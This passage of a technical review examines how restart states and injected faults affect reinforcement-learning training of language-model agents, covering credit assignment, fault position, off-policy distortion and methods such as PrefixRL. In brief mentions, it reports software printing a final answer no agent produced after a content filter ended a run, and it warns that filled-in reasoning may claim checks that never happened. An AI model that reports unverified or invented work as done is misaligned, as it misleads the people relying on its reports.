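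Variance was also a poor guide to the number of siblings per branch point. He and colleagues calculate that two should be best in theory, but four did better in practice, at 67.8% against 64.8%.

### Steps before the branch get no expected credit

BPO also tries to credit the steps that led to a branch point. An earlier step *t*′ receives a discounted share of the advantage at each later branch point *t*:

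credit for step *t*′ = Σ λ^(*t* − *t*′) × advantage at *t*, with λ = 0.95.

The agent can't learn whether an earlier step was good from the advantages passed back from a later branch. For example, if the agent chooses a port number at step 6 and the branch is at step 41, the discount is 0.95³⁵, or about 0.17. The successful sibling passes back +0.17, and each of the three failures passes back a third as much with the opposite sign, or about −0.06. Before rounding, the total is zero, because leave-one-out advantages always sum to zero across siblings.

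Using only the backbone's advantage would not help. The backbone is no more likely than its siblings to do better than average, so its expected advantage is zero as well, whether the port number was right or wrong. The proof that BPO is unbiased covers the actions at the branch point but not the steps before it.

He and colleagues nevertheless found that removing this backward credit lowered performance by 1.8 to 2.4 points. Differences between training runs could explain some of the drop, or their program may not follow the formula exactly. Taken literally, the formula also gives no credit to steps after the last branch point, so an agent that reconnects, checks the records and changes the remaining ones would be rewarded only for reconnecting.

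When an early decision causes a fault that surfaces late, the trainer has to teach that decision by branching there too, including ordinary full attempts, or comparing the states that different prefixes reach. Du and colleagues make this comparison with their paired advantages.

### Experiments that vary the depth

The closest thing to a test of depth in language-model training comes from Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*. Their method takes a failed attempt, picks one point in it, and has the model try eight new continuations from there. If *r* is the point's position as a fraction of the attempt, the chance of picking it is proportional to

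*r*^γ × *R*(*r*),

where *R*(*r*) estimates how likely it is that at least one continuation will succeed. A larger γ favours later points. With γ = 2, the first factor is 16 times as large for a point 80% of the way through as for one 20% of the way through.

Guo and colleagues tried six values of γ with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. When γ was −20, nearly all restarts came from the very beginning.

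| γ | −20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65.8% |

A moderate preference for later points in the trajectory worked best, and a strong one lost almost all of the benefit. Scores differed by at most 2.2 points across settings, and each setting has only one score, so the exact peak may be due to chance.

The decline probably occurs because later states in failed attempts are harder to recover from. The researchers tested 6,346 positions in 636 failed attempts, running eight continuations from each position. In their fitted model, the odds that at least one continuation succeeds fall by a factor of about 13 from the beginning of an attempt to its end, because a later prefix is more likely to already contain the fatal mistake. This would matter less when a trainer injects a late fault into sound work, since nothing before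 the fault needs correcting.

The method also helped a model that answers questions by searching for evidence over several steps. On one test set it scored 45.1%, compared with 42.4% for branching at random points and 39.0% for GRPO. On another, it scored 43.9% and random branching scored 43.7%. The two branching methods differ in more than depth, so even the larger gap can't be attributed to depth alone.

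Image generation provides a counterexample to any general rule that later branches teach more. Image-generation models turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) trains them with branching attempts and compares branching early with branching late. Early branching did better on all three rewards. It also did better in a simpler version of the method, where both schedules produced the same number of finished images. Software tasks may be quite different.

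### Where real failures begin

Late faults may be rare, even if agents can learn clear lessons from them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six systems, most of them teams of agents answering research questions. They looked in each run for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and its median position was 18% of the way through. For most runs, they could also measure the distance from that fault to its visible symptom, and the median was 67% of the run's length.

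In a 50-step run, these figures would put the fault at about step 9 and the symptom more than thirty steps later. That is much closer to the wrong port number than to the server that restarts at step 41. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues' annotated coding runs, in which the first error typically came early.

They then found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had spread to state that the agents shared.

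This counts against relying on late restarts alone, because in most of these runs an episode that began near the end would start with the bad plan already in the agent's context. A trainer can still restart from before the plan was made and reward better plans.

Some of the early bias comes from the method, because looking for the earliest contributing fault tends to turn up early ones. In 34 of the runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure. Many runs were also too short for faults to occur late, with a median of nine steps in the largest group. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and no human annotators repeated the work. However, 88 of the runs already had human labels marking the step that decided the failure. The fault Claude identified was at the same step in 40 of these runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11.

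The researchers also found a late fault they had not been looking for. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators blamed other agents for most of these failures.

### What a late improvement is worth

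Counting faults can understate the importance of late ones, because an agent that fails early never reaches them. A late failure also wastes more good work. For example, *Recycling Failures* (2026) tracks reasoning attempts that go wrong only in their last few steps.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, found a late bottleneck when they trained a small neural network to play a card game in which a winning run takes several hundred decisions. In an early measurement at the lowest difficulty, the boss at the end of the third act accounted for 7% of the network's decisions and 59% of its losses. The network therefore had about 19 times as many losses per decision in that fight as elsewhere.

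Not all of these losses were strictly late faults, because a poor deck built in the first act may make the last fight unwinnable. Chen and Xie's training method allows for this. When saved states are available, half of all episodes begin from them, and the method chooses among twelve kinds of situation based on where recent full runs were lost. A loss in a fight counts 65% toward that fight and 35% toward the start of the act, where the deck-building choices began.

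A study of 18 training runs compared this failure-driven rule with choosing evenly among the twelve situations. For one game character, the rule did better in all three pairs of runs, by 3.6 percentage points on average. For another, the effect was small and changed direction between runs. The experiment tested practice where failures happen, which is often late in this game, so it supports late practice only indirectly.

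Chen and Xie also show that loss counts can be a misleading guide to which stage an agent should practise. Suppose an agent gets through the first stage of a task in 60% of attempts and then through the second in 50% of those, so it completes 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of attempts. It loses more attempts in the first stage (40%) than in the second (30%). But raising the second stage's success rate by ten points adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 points to overall success, while raising the first's by ten adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.

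The same calculation works for the database agent. It gets through the first forty steps in 13% of attempts and finishes 16% of those, so about 87% of all attempts fail in the first part and 11% in the second. Yet raising the success rate of the first part by ten percentage points would add 1.6 points to overall success, nearly the same as the 1.3 points gained by raising that of the second part by ten.

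Practising late faults from a restart state also takes far fewer steps than running a full episode, and it becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at the early steps. If the agent got through the first forty steps 90% of the time, raising its success rate on the remaining steps by 10 percentage points would raise overall success by 9 points. This favours spending more of the budget on late faults once the agent can handle the early steps.

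### Whether recovery carries over

The position of a fault would hardly matter if practice on one fault helped with every other. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1,259 recorded runs of computer and web agents. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help.

The researchers then looked at every case in which an agent had recovered from one error and later made another in the same run. Agents recovered from the second error 76.0% of the time when it was the same type as the first and 47.5% of the time when it was a different type, slightly below the 51.7% for all errors in the collection. When agents recovered from both errors, the second recovery took no longer than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

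These figures suggest that recovery skills are fairly specific. An agent that has learned to resume a half-finished database change may be no better at noticing a wrong total in a spreadsheet. If so, the range of fault types used in training would matter at least as much as where in the trajectory they occur.

But the figures can't show that the first recovery caused the second. An agent that has just fixed one type of error is probably good at fixing that type anyway. The method also pairs each recovery with every later error, so an agent that makes the same error five times and corrects it each time contributes ten successful pairs. And in every same-type pair, the agent repeated a type of error it had already corrected, so recovering did not reliably teach it to avoid that error.

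The agent wasn't trained between the two errors either, so any benefit came from having the first recovery in its context. The study by Duan and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether training on late faults would help with early ones, or the reverse.

### Why takeover depth does not measure lateness

In CUA-Recovery, agents did worse when they took over long after an error. This does not show that late faults are harder, because takeover depth measures how long a fault has been present rather than its lateness, which is how much of the task came before it. The database task shows that the two can vary separately.

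| Fault | New agent takes over | Steps before the fault | Takeover depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong port number at step 6 | After step 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong port number at step 6 | After step 40 | 5 | 34 |
| Whole script run again at step 42 | After step 42 | 41 | 0 |

The second row has the greatest depth and an early fault. The third has a late fault and no depth at all.

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of help separately. They found the first error in each of 312 failed runs on a simulated phone and started new agents at fixed points around it. The first kind of help, rewinding, starts the agent just before the error instead of just after it. The second leaves the error in place but supplies a good next action instead of a bad one.

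| Steps before the error | Runs | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a good next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | 8.8 points | −1.0 points |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 7.7 points | 7.6 points |
| 7 or more | 96 | 3.4 points | 5.9 points |

Avoiding the mistake was worth far more than a good first response to it for the earliest errors, but slightly less for the latest ones. The balance shifted by 12.2 points between the first and last rows (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8).

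This modestly supports practising repair of late errors and prevention of early ones. However, the three groups contain different tasks, and "late" here means only seven or more steps in. Lim and colleagues also measured how existing agents respond to help, not what they learn from practice.

### Fewer chances to notice a late fault

A broken connection produces an error message, but some faults are silent, and the agent learns of them only if it later sees evidence that contradicts what it believes. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, studied when such evidence appears. They injected false information into simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. In one kind of fault, the agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation does not change. The agent can discover this only by looking at the reservation again.

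In the main set of runs with this fault, agents acted on the false report 101 times. In 17 of these cases, the agent had already seen the contradicting record. In 27 it saw the record only afterwards, and in 57 it never saw it.

Whether evidence appears depends heavily on what the agent does. One model checked the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while another checked in none of its 30. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged checking, the number of runs with a check fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and the number in which agents believed the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

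He, Dong and colleagues did not vary the position of the fault, but an earlier fault leaves the agent more opportunities to notice it. After a silent fault at step 6 of 50, the agent makes 44 more observations, compared with nine after a fault at step 41. If each observation had an independent 5% chance of exposing the fault, the agent would see contradicting evidence in 90% of runs with the early fault and 37% of runs with the late one.

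In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence arrived after the agent had relied on the false report, the agent had stopped defending the report by the end, though it had not necessarily repaired the reservation. A fault in the last few steps often leaves no time for such a correction.

Agents sometimes see contradicting evidence and still fail to act on it. Another kind of fault moved the return date of a trip. The contradicting information arrived together with the false date, but agents accepted the date in all 149 runs. Wang and colleagues likewise found contradicting evidence in 68 of their 95 failed runs, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it.

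An agent can't count on stumbling across a silent late fault, so it has to decide to check its work, which is a useful habit at any point in a task. But if it never checks, every attempt fails and GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures. A trainer might have to start with earlier or more obvious versions of the fault until some attempts succeed.

### What a fair comparison would need

No published experiment appears to have compared otherwise identical agents trained on early faults with those trained on late faults. Training methods that inject faults tend to spread them across a run. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), for example, inserts a wrong action and its correction before a randomly chosen step of an expert's run.

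A small experiment in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has some of the right controls. Its task has four stages, and failed actions use up the agent's time. One group of agents always trained from the first stage. The other had the same training budget but spent part of it starting equally often from all four stages. The second group earned more reward in tests that started from the first stage. This shows that access to later stages can help, but it doesn't separate the effect of late practice from the effect of varied practice.

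A direct comparison could use a version of the database task with several similar scripts, so that the same connection can break during the first or the last of them. Five things would have to be the same or be measured:

- **The type of fault.** The connection should drop halfway through a script in both cases, with the same error message and the same damage. Otherwise the experiment compares two faults and not two positions.
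- **Solvability.** A scripted repair should succeed at both positions, and the trainer should record how often the untrained agent succeeds. With the assumptions used so far, the agent would finish 16% of attempts after a fault at step 41, but only 2.6% after the same fault at step 6, because 44 steps remain in which to fail. Groups of eight would then be mixed 75% of the time for the late fault and 19% for the early one.
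- **The remaining step budget.** A limit of 50 steps leaves nine after the late fault and 44 after the early one. Both agents should have the same number of spare steps beyond what the rest of the task requires, so that neither fails just because it ran out of room for a repair.
- **Total environment steps.** An episode that begins just before step 41 is at most 10 steps long, and one that begins just before step 6 can take 45. With equal numbers of episodes, the early group would get 4.5 times as many steps of experience. Equal totals are fairer, and they should include the steps spent on creating the saved states.
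- **Tests at every position.** Each agent should face faults near the beginning, middle and end of new tasks, as well as tasks without any fault. If the late-trained agent did better only on late faults, it would have learned something about that position, and not more in general.

Some of the difference in solvability between early and late faults is a real advantage of late faults, so a trainer who wants the most improvement per step should leave it in. To answer the narrower question of whether agents learn more from late faults when both are equally solvable, a researcher should match the starting success rates, for instance by making the work after the early fault easier.

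A late fault also has a long history before it and little work after it. Varying these separately takes four versions of the task, one for each combination of long or short history and much or little remaining work.

| | 9 steps remain after the fault | 44 steps remain after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps come before | Short task (15 steps) | Early fault (50 steps) |
| 40 steps come before | Late fault (50 steps) | Long task (85 steps) |

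If agents learn more in the left-hand column, the advantage comes from being close to the reward, and short tasks would provide that without restarts. If they learn more in the bottom row, the advantage comes from practising with a long history in context, which short tasks can't provide.

The comparison would also need one group trained on faults at random positions and another trained without faults. Each group would need several training runs, because Chen and Xie's results for one character changed direction from run to run, and repeated tests of a single trained agent can't reveal that variation. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 35% would take roughly 1,400 test attempts per group, even if training always produced the same agent.

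Finally, the results would apply only under the conditions of the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on fault injection in which direct measurements of recovery reversed published conclusions. In that work, the software's configuration, its workload, the state left by earlier recoveries and the timing of the fault all affected the outcome. An agent that has already repaired one broken connection may respond differently to the next, so the record of each run also has to include the number of earlier faults.

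## What restarting from off-policy states distorts

An agent that trains from restart states practises a different mix of situations from the one it meets in real tasks. Many restart states are off-policy, meaning that something other than the current policy reached them, such as a demonstrator, another model or an older version of the agent. This difference can be harmless, but it can also teach the agent the wrong thing.

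Restarting from off-policy states is harmless in one idealised case, where the agent can see everything that affects what happens next and its policy works like a lookup table with a separate entry for every state. The best action just after step 40 is then the same whether the agent got there itself or the trainer put it there. One policy is best from every state, so changing the starting states does not change which policy is best. Kakade and Langford (2002) start from this well-known fact in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

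A restart also leaves the environment's own behaviour alone, as Tavakoli and colleagues point out. A connection that fails one time in ten still fails one time in ten. (This assumes a faithful restore, without a jump in the clock or an expired login token.)

*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a table-like policy still converges to the best possible result when training gives states the wrong weights because it ignores a discount on later steps. The wrong weights affect only the speed. The proof requires every relevant state to keep some weight, and this condition also matters for restarts, although they change the weights for a different reason.

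Language-model agents don't fit the idealised case because their training covers only some states, they can't observe everything that matters, and a single set of weights determines their behaviour in every state.

### The restart-distribution bound

Kakade and Langford call the trainer's choice of starting states a restart distribution. They wanted one because improvements in states that the agent seldom reaches hardly change its score from ordinary starts, even when it needs those improvements to do well. In one of their examples, an agent moves between two states and at first spends 20% of its time in the second. What it learns in the first state makes it visit the second less often, until it spends only about one ten-millionth of its time there and progress stalls. Starting some episodes in the second state would give the agent regular training there.

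The risk is that an agent could do well from the restart states and badly from the ordinary ones. Kakade and Langford limit this risk with a bound:

gap ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × the largest value of *b*(*s*) / μ(*s*) over all states *s*.

- The gap is how much more reward the best policy earns from the ordinary starts than the trained policy does.
- ε is the remaining advantage. It measures how much the agent could still gain, on average, by choosing better actions in the states it visits when it starts from the restart distribution.
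- *b*(*s*) is the share of its time that the best policy spends in state *s* when it begins from the ordinary starts.
- μ(*s*) is the share of training episodes that begin in state *s*.
- γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

The bound follows in three steps. First, the gap equals the average advantage that the agent misses in the states the best policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Second, training reduces the missed advantage in a different set of states, so this step multiplies by the largest ratio, over all states, of the best policy's visits to the agent's visits in training. Third, an episode spends at least a share 1 − γ of its discounted time in its starting state, so μ(*s*) can replace the agent's visits if the bound is divided by 1 − γ again.

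With γ = 0.98, the first fraction is 2,500 × ε, so the bound is far too loose to predict a score. The ratio is the useful part, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls it the distribution mismatch coefficient. Suppose the best policy passes through 50 states and spends 2% of its time in each. If the trainer spreads the restarts evenly over those 50 states, the ratio is 1. If the trainer spreads them evenly over 1,000 states, 950 of which the best policy never visits, each state gets 0.1% of the restarts and the ratio is 20. The agent then has to make its remaining advantage 20 times smaller to get the same guarantee. The irrelevant states do no direct harm here, but they take practice away from the states the best policy visits.

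Leaving out a state that the best policy visits is worse, because it makes the ratio infinite, as *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes. Restarting from all possible states with equal probability would keep the ratio no larger than the number of states. But a language-model agent's state includes its whole history, so the number of states is enormous.

The bound also counts the states that follow a late fault as relevant only if the best policy could reach them. A server restart at step 41 meets this condition because it can happen to the best policy too. Running the whole script twice does not, because the best policy would never do it. The bound therefore assigns no value to practice at repairing that mistake, even though an agent that will keep making mistakes still needs it.

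### A route the agent never reconsiders

Here is an invented example of missing coverage. At step 5, the database agent chooses between editing the live table in place, which is fragile, and building a new table and swapping the two, which is safer. It picks the fragile route 95% of the time, though that route succeeds in only 60% of attempts, compared with 90% for the safer one.

The trainer takes every restart state from step 40 of the fragile route. Practice there raises that route's success rate from 60% to 80%, and the agent's overall success rate rises with it:

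- before: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 90% = 61.5%
- after: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 90% = 80.5%

An agent that always chose the safer route would have succeeded 90% of the time without any practice at step 40, which is better than the trained agent does even after this seemingly large improvement. The trained agent could not learn that its choice at step 5 was the main problem, because no training episode included that step. Even if 80% is the best any policy could do from the restart states, so that ε is zero, the agent is still 9.5 points short.

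The practice also makes the choice harder to learn later. The safer route's advantage has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so full attempts provide a weaker signal in its favour.

The remedy is to keep original starts in the mix. In a group of eight full attempts, this agent takes the safer route at least once 34% of the time, and those groups can show that it works better. The share of original starts matters. Suppose a fraction *m* of episodes begin at the original start, and the agent falls short of the best policy by Δ on average over all its starts. Its shortfall on the original task can then be as large as

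Δ / *m*.

If a quarter of episodes begin from the original start, an average shortfall of 2 points across all episodes could mean a shortfall of 8 points on the real task. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses training with starts at every distance from the end and finds the same factor. Its guarantee also weakens as the smallest share of episodes at any distance shrinks, which favours equal shares. Whatever the shares, a trainer should judge progress by tests from the original start, because the success rate in training depends on the mix of starts.

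### PrefixRL: restarts mixed with the original problems

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested such a mix on maths problems that a model almost never solves. Their method, PrefixRL, works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 problems that Llama 3.1 8B failed in all of 512 attempts. (They had first trained this model to reason at length.)
2. Keep sampling from the same model until it has produced one correct solution to each problem.
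3. Cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gives 3,000 problems with part of the solution attached.
4. Train on these and the 1,000 original problems together, using rewards from the model's own attempts.

The trainer masks the gradient on the prefix, as in other methods that start from prefixes. This masking matters here because the prefixes are so unlikely under the current policy. When Setlur and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions before reinforcement learning, its answers became much less varied, and after about 100 updates its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts began to fall.

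PrefixRL reached the same training reward as that alternative with half the compute, including the compute used to find the correct solutions. At equal compute, its accuracy on the original versions of the training problems was 30 points higher with Qwen3 4B and 45 points higher with Llama, where it was more than three times the alternative's accuracy.

The gains carried over to new problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, PrefixRL scored 12 points higher than the fine-tuned alternative. Setlur and colleagues also report a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME, apparently against a weaker baseline, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT, another competition.

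#### What the theory guarantees

The objective adds the expected reward on the prefixed problems to the expected reward on the original ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that maximizing this sum also maximizes the expected reward on the original problems, provided that every stored solution is correct and the model can represent a policy that writes all of them. That policy solves every original and prefixed problem, so it earns the highest possible score on both parts. Any policy that matches its total must do the same.

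This guarantee excludes many restart states that are important for practicing on faults. If a prefix comes from a run that failed because of the agent's own mistake, no correct solution begins with it. A run in which the connection dropped and the agent repaired the damage fits the assumptions better, because it ended in success. Even then, the proof covers written text, not an environment where the same action can have different results.

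A second theorem describes the speed of learning. After *T* updates with *N* attempts each, the remaining gap to the best policy is at most of the order of

√(KL / *T*) + √(log(*T* × |*F*| / δ) / *N*).

KL measures how unlikely the stored solutions are under the starting model. |*F*| is the number of candidate functions for predicting future reward, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term shrinks with more attempts per update. It includes no penalty for mismatched states because the algorithm learns and evaluates its predictions on the same prefixes.

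Setlur and colleagues argue that KL stays small when the solutions come from the model itself, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to find one. A solution found once in 1,000 attempts would give a KL of about 6.9. But that figure applies to a policy that produces any of the model's correct solutions, while their assumption requires a policy that produces exactly the stored solution. For a solution thousands of tokens long, the KL for that policy could be in the hundreds or more.

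They also prove that on some problems ordinary training needs a number of attempts exponential in the length of the solution, while PrefixRL does not, for the same reason as in the ten-step corridor. The algorithm in the theorems differs somewhat from the one in the experiments, in that it uses a learned predictor of future reward and makes new cuts for every update.

#### Improvement without original starts

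In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained the model only on problems with prefixes, and its accuracy on the original problems still rose. They call this back-generalization. Accuracy improved first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, the effect took much longer to appear but was measurable after 800 updates.

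A language model uses the same weights throughout a solution, so the agent in the two-route example might learn something about step 5 from practice at step 40. A lookup table could not improve this way, because practice in one state leaves the entries for all other states unchanged.

The model learned more than the content of the prefixes. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in about 90% of its continuations. Training steadily reduced the model's use of the theorem and increased its use of another approach that had appeared in under 2% of attempts. The same shift occurred when the model attempted the original problem.

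Transfer also depended on how closely the prefix and the practised part were related. Setlur and colleagues put one problem and its solution in the context and trained the model to solve a second problem. When both problems needed the same strategy, the model's chance of at least one success in four attempts reached 63% on the second problem and 60% on the first, which it had never practised. Ordinary training on the second problem alone brought it to only 18%. The context gave no such benefit when the problems were unrelated.

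An agent's choice of route at step 5 may have less in common with its repair at step 41 than two parts of a proof have with each other. Nobody has shown that practicing late repairs improves early decisions in a software task, so starting episodes from the original state is still the safer way to teach those decisions.

### A warning sign that usually means nothing

Restarts can also teach an agent the wrong lesson about states it does visit. This happens when the agent has to judge from imperfect signs whether something is wrong.

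Take another invented example. After the script runs, a warning sometimes appears in the log. It appears in 90% of states with a half-changed database and in 10% of healthy ones. In training, half of the restart states are faulty, so the chance of a fault after a warning is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

In real tasks, suppose that only 2% of databases are half-changed at this point. The same warning then implies a chance of

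(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16%.

The agent has correctly learned what the warning means in training, but most warnings in real tasks are false alarms. How much this mismatch hurts the agent's performance depends on what the agent can do about a warning. The next table also uses invented success rates.

| Response to the warning | Success if faulty | Success if healthy | Average in training | Average in real tasks |
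|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0% | 100% | 10% | 84% |
| Repair at once | 90% | 70% | 88% | 73% |
| Check, then repair only if necessary | 90% | 99% | 91% | 98% |

If the agent considers only the first two responses, training strongly favours repairing at once. In real tasks with a warning, repairing at once scores 11 points lower than carrying on, because unnecessary repairs sometimes break good work. It is the better choice only if more than about 3.6% of all states are faulty.

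Checking is the best response in both training and real tasks, because the agent no longer has to guess about the fault. But it beats an immediate repair by only 3 points in training, compared with about 25 in real tasks. A training mix full of faults therefore gives the agent little reason to learn to check, even though checking would protect it from the distortions the mix introduces. This may be one reason Bu and colleagues' desktop agents did worse with 30% recovery examples than with none.

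An agent may also be unable to see how many steps are left. If an episode restarts at step 40 of 50 but allows 50 more steps, the agent can learn repairs too slow for the 10 steps that would remain in a real attempt. Tavakoli and colleagues avoid this in their episodic restarts by subtracting the steps already taken from the time limit.

Even when the agent observes the full state, a policy with limited capacity may be unable to respond to each state separately. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. A single number α sets the policy's chance of going left in two states, and the best value is 1. If the trainer weights states by how often a random policy visits them, the gradient is zero at every value of α, so the policy never improves. If it weights them by the policy's own visits, the gradient is (1 +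 α) / 4, so training moves α toward 1.

### Reweighting, and why full correction defeats the purpose

Liu and colleagues correct such errors by multiplying each sample's contribution by two ratios:

The importance weight for a state-action pair is (how often the current policy visits the state / how often the data contain it) × (how likely the current policy is to take the action / how likely the data collector was to take it).

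In a restarted episode, the current policy chooses every action after the restart, so the second ratio is 1 and only the states need correcting.

They tested the correction on fixed datasets from a pole-balancing task and an HIV treatment simulator. In both, the corrected algorithm eventually did consistently better than the same algorithm without the state ratio. The pole-balancing data came from random actions, which averaged 22 points out of 200. A few numbers can describe a state in either task. The ratio would be much harder to estimate for a language-model agent, whose exact context may never occur twice.

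In the warning example, the trainer could group states by whether they contain a fault. A faulty episode would get a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and a healthy one 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. In training too, there would then be a 16% chance of a fault after the warning. But 500 faulty episodes out of 1,000 would carry only 2% of the total weight, so most of the practice at repairing databases would be lost.

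Correcting for how rarely the agent reaches a state would be even worse. An untrained agent in the ten-step corridor reaches position 8 about once in 256 attempts. If every episode starts there, the full correction multiplies the gradient from those episodes by 1/256. This restores the original objective, but also the nearly flat gradient that made restarts necessary.

Partial reweighting makes more sense, because the fault rate matters only while the agent is deciding whether something is wrong. A trainer could apply the weights only to actions up to the point where the agent confirms the fault, and give the repair its full weight. A simpler option is to start mostly from healthy states in episodes that test the agent's judgement, and from faulty states in episodes where an error message already shows the fault.

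Reweighting text that another policy wrote is riskier, because the action ratios no longer equal 1. Setlur and colleagues tried this as an alternative to PrefixRL by training the model directly on correct solutions, with a weight for each token. Some weights were as small as 0.001. The gradient was noisy and spiked at one point, and training could collapse.

### Histories the agent did not write

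When a trainer restores another model's run, the agent continues from a history that it would probably never have written. The other model may use different commands, keep longer notes or divide the work differently. The agent therefore spends part of its effort working out the other model's approach, as it would if it inherited a sandbox without the previous agent's reasoning. Practice from these states can still be useful, since the computer-use agent that Hu and colleagues trained on recoveries could also repair other agents' failures.

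Missing reasoning causes a particular problem when the record contains only the other model's commands. The agent can see that the other model wrote port 5433 into the configuration file, but not whether it had checked the number or guessed. A trainer can ask a language model to fill in the missing reasoning, but the result may include false claims, such as "I have confirmed the port with the server." An agent trained from such histories could learn to trust claims that nobody verified. If many of those claims turn out to be false, it could instead learn to distrust its own accurate notes.

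The best evidence that style alone matters little comes from PrefixRL (Setlur et al.), which trained the Llama model on prefixes written by Qwen3 4B, a model from another company. These worked about as well as Llama's own prefixes, both on the training problems and on AIME. Training Qwen on Llama's prefixes was also effective. However, the prefixes included full reasoning and came from correct solutions, so the experiment does not show what happens when reasoning is missing or invented, or when the history contains errors.

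#### Errors in the context

Errors in the history can cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues isolated this effect with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The model became less accurate as the share of errors in its history grew, an effect they call self-conditioning. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when the history had no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline.

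Larger models were no less prone to the effect, but models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites both findings and reports that, in its own task, inserted blocks of text harmed the model's written running count far more than its processing of each item. An agent that keeps its own tally of changed records might be vulnerable in the same way.

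Agents also repeat errors because they build on earlier work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how partial code edits, stored assumptions and intermediate tables persist and distort later steps. As tasks get longer, agents increasingly patch the visible symptom instead of rechecking the assumption behind it. Reasoning before each action may prevent an agent from copying a careless pattern, but it does not correct a wrong port number in a file that the agent never reopens.

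A low success rate from a restart state may mean that the fault is hard to handle, or that the history before it is making the agent careless. To measure how hard the broken connection is to handle, a trainer should use a history without other errors. To make an agent more resilient, the trainer can include some flawed histories on purpose. In PrefixRL, use of the Erdős–Gallai theorem declined, which suggests that a model can learn to abandon an unhelpful approach in its context, though an unhelpful approach is not the same as a mistake.

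Collecting fresh states from the current policy avoids training on histories the agent didn't produce, because the style, reasoning and errors are then its own. But the agent must again reach late states by itself, which takes the database agent about 136 steps per arrival. A trainer might therefore begin with states from other sources and replace them as the agent gets further on its own.

### Keeping restart states useful as the agent changes

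States from the agent's own past also go out of date, which is why Xie and colleagues discard their oldest saved failures. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, go further and update the choice of restart states after every episode. Their agent has to cross a maze in which a narrow bridge between pits of lava connects two large areas. Falling into the lava ends the episode. The restart states come from an expert's demonstrations, and each gets the weight

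*w* = the larger of (*H* − *L*) / *H* and δ,

where *H* is the maximum length of an episode, *L* is the length of the latest episode from that state, and δ is a small number that keeps every state in use. With a limit of 500 steps, a state whose last episode ended after 50 steps gets a weight of 0.9, and one whose episode lasted 450 steps gets 0.1. The method also passes part of each update on to similar states. Practice therefore concentrates on places where the agent soon dies, such as the edge of the bridge.

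The agent learned to cross the maze reliably using about 150 demonstrated states. It learned faster, and handled unfamiliar starting positions better, than methods given 15 times as much expert data. This success depended on which demonstrated states it started from. Agents that started evenly from all of them learned far more slowly, and so did agents that started mostly near the goal and gradually spread out, much as in a reverse curriculum.

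In another version, Mehra and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, according to how dangerous each state was for an agent acting at random. This agent learned even faster at first, because the weights were accurate for an untrained policy. Later it became worse at coping with unfamiliar starting positions, while the agent with updated weights did not. The fixed weights had evidently stopped suiting the agent as its policy changed.

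These results come from one maze, though with 25 runs per method. Episode length would be a poor measure of danger for coding agents, which usually keep going long after they have failed. A trainer could instead use the recent success rate from each state, but would need a way to exclude states from which success is impossible.

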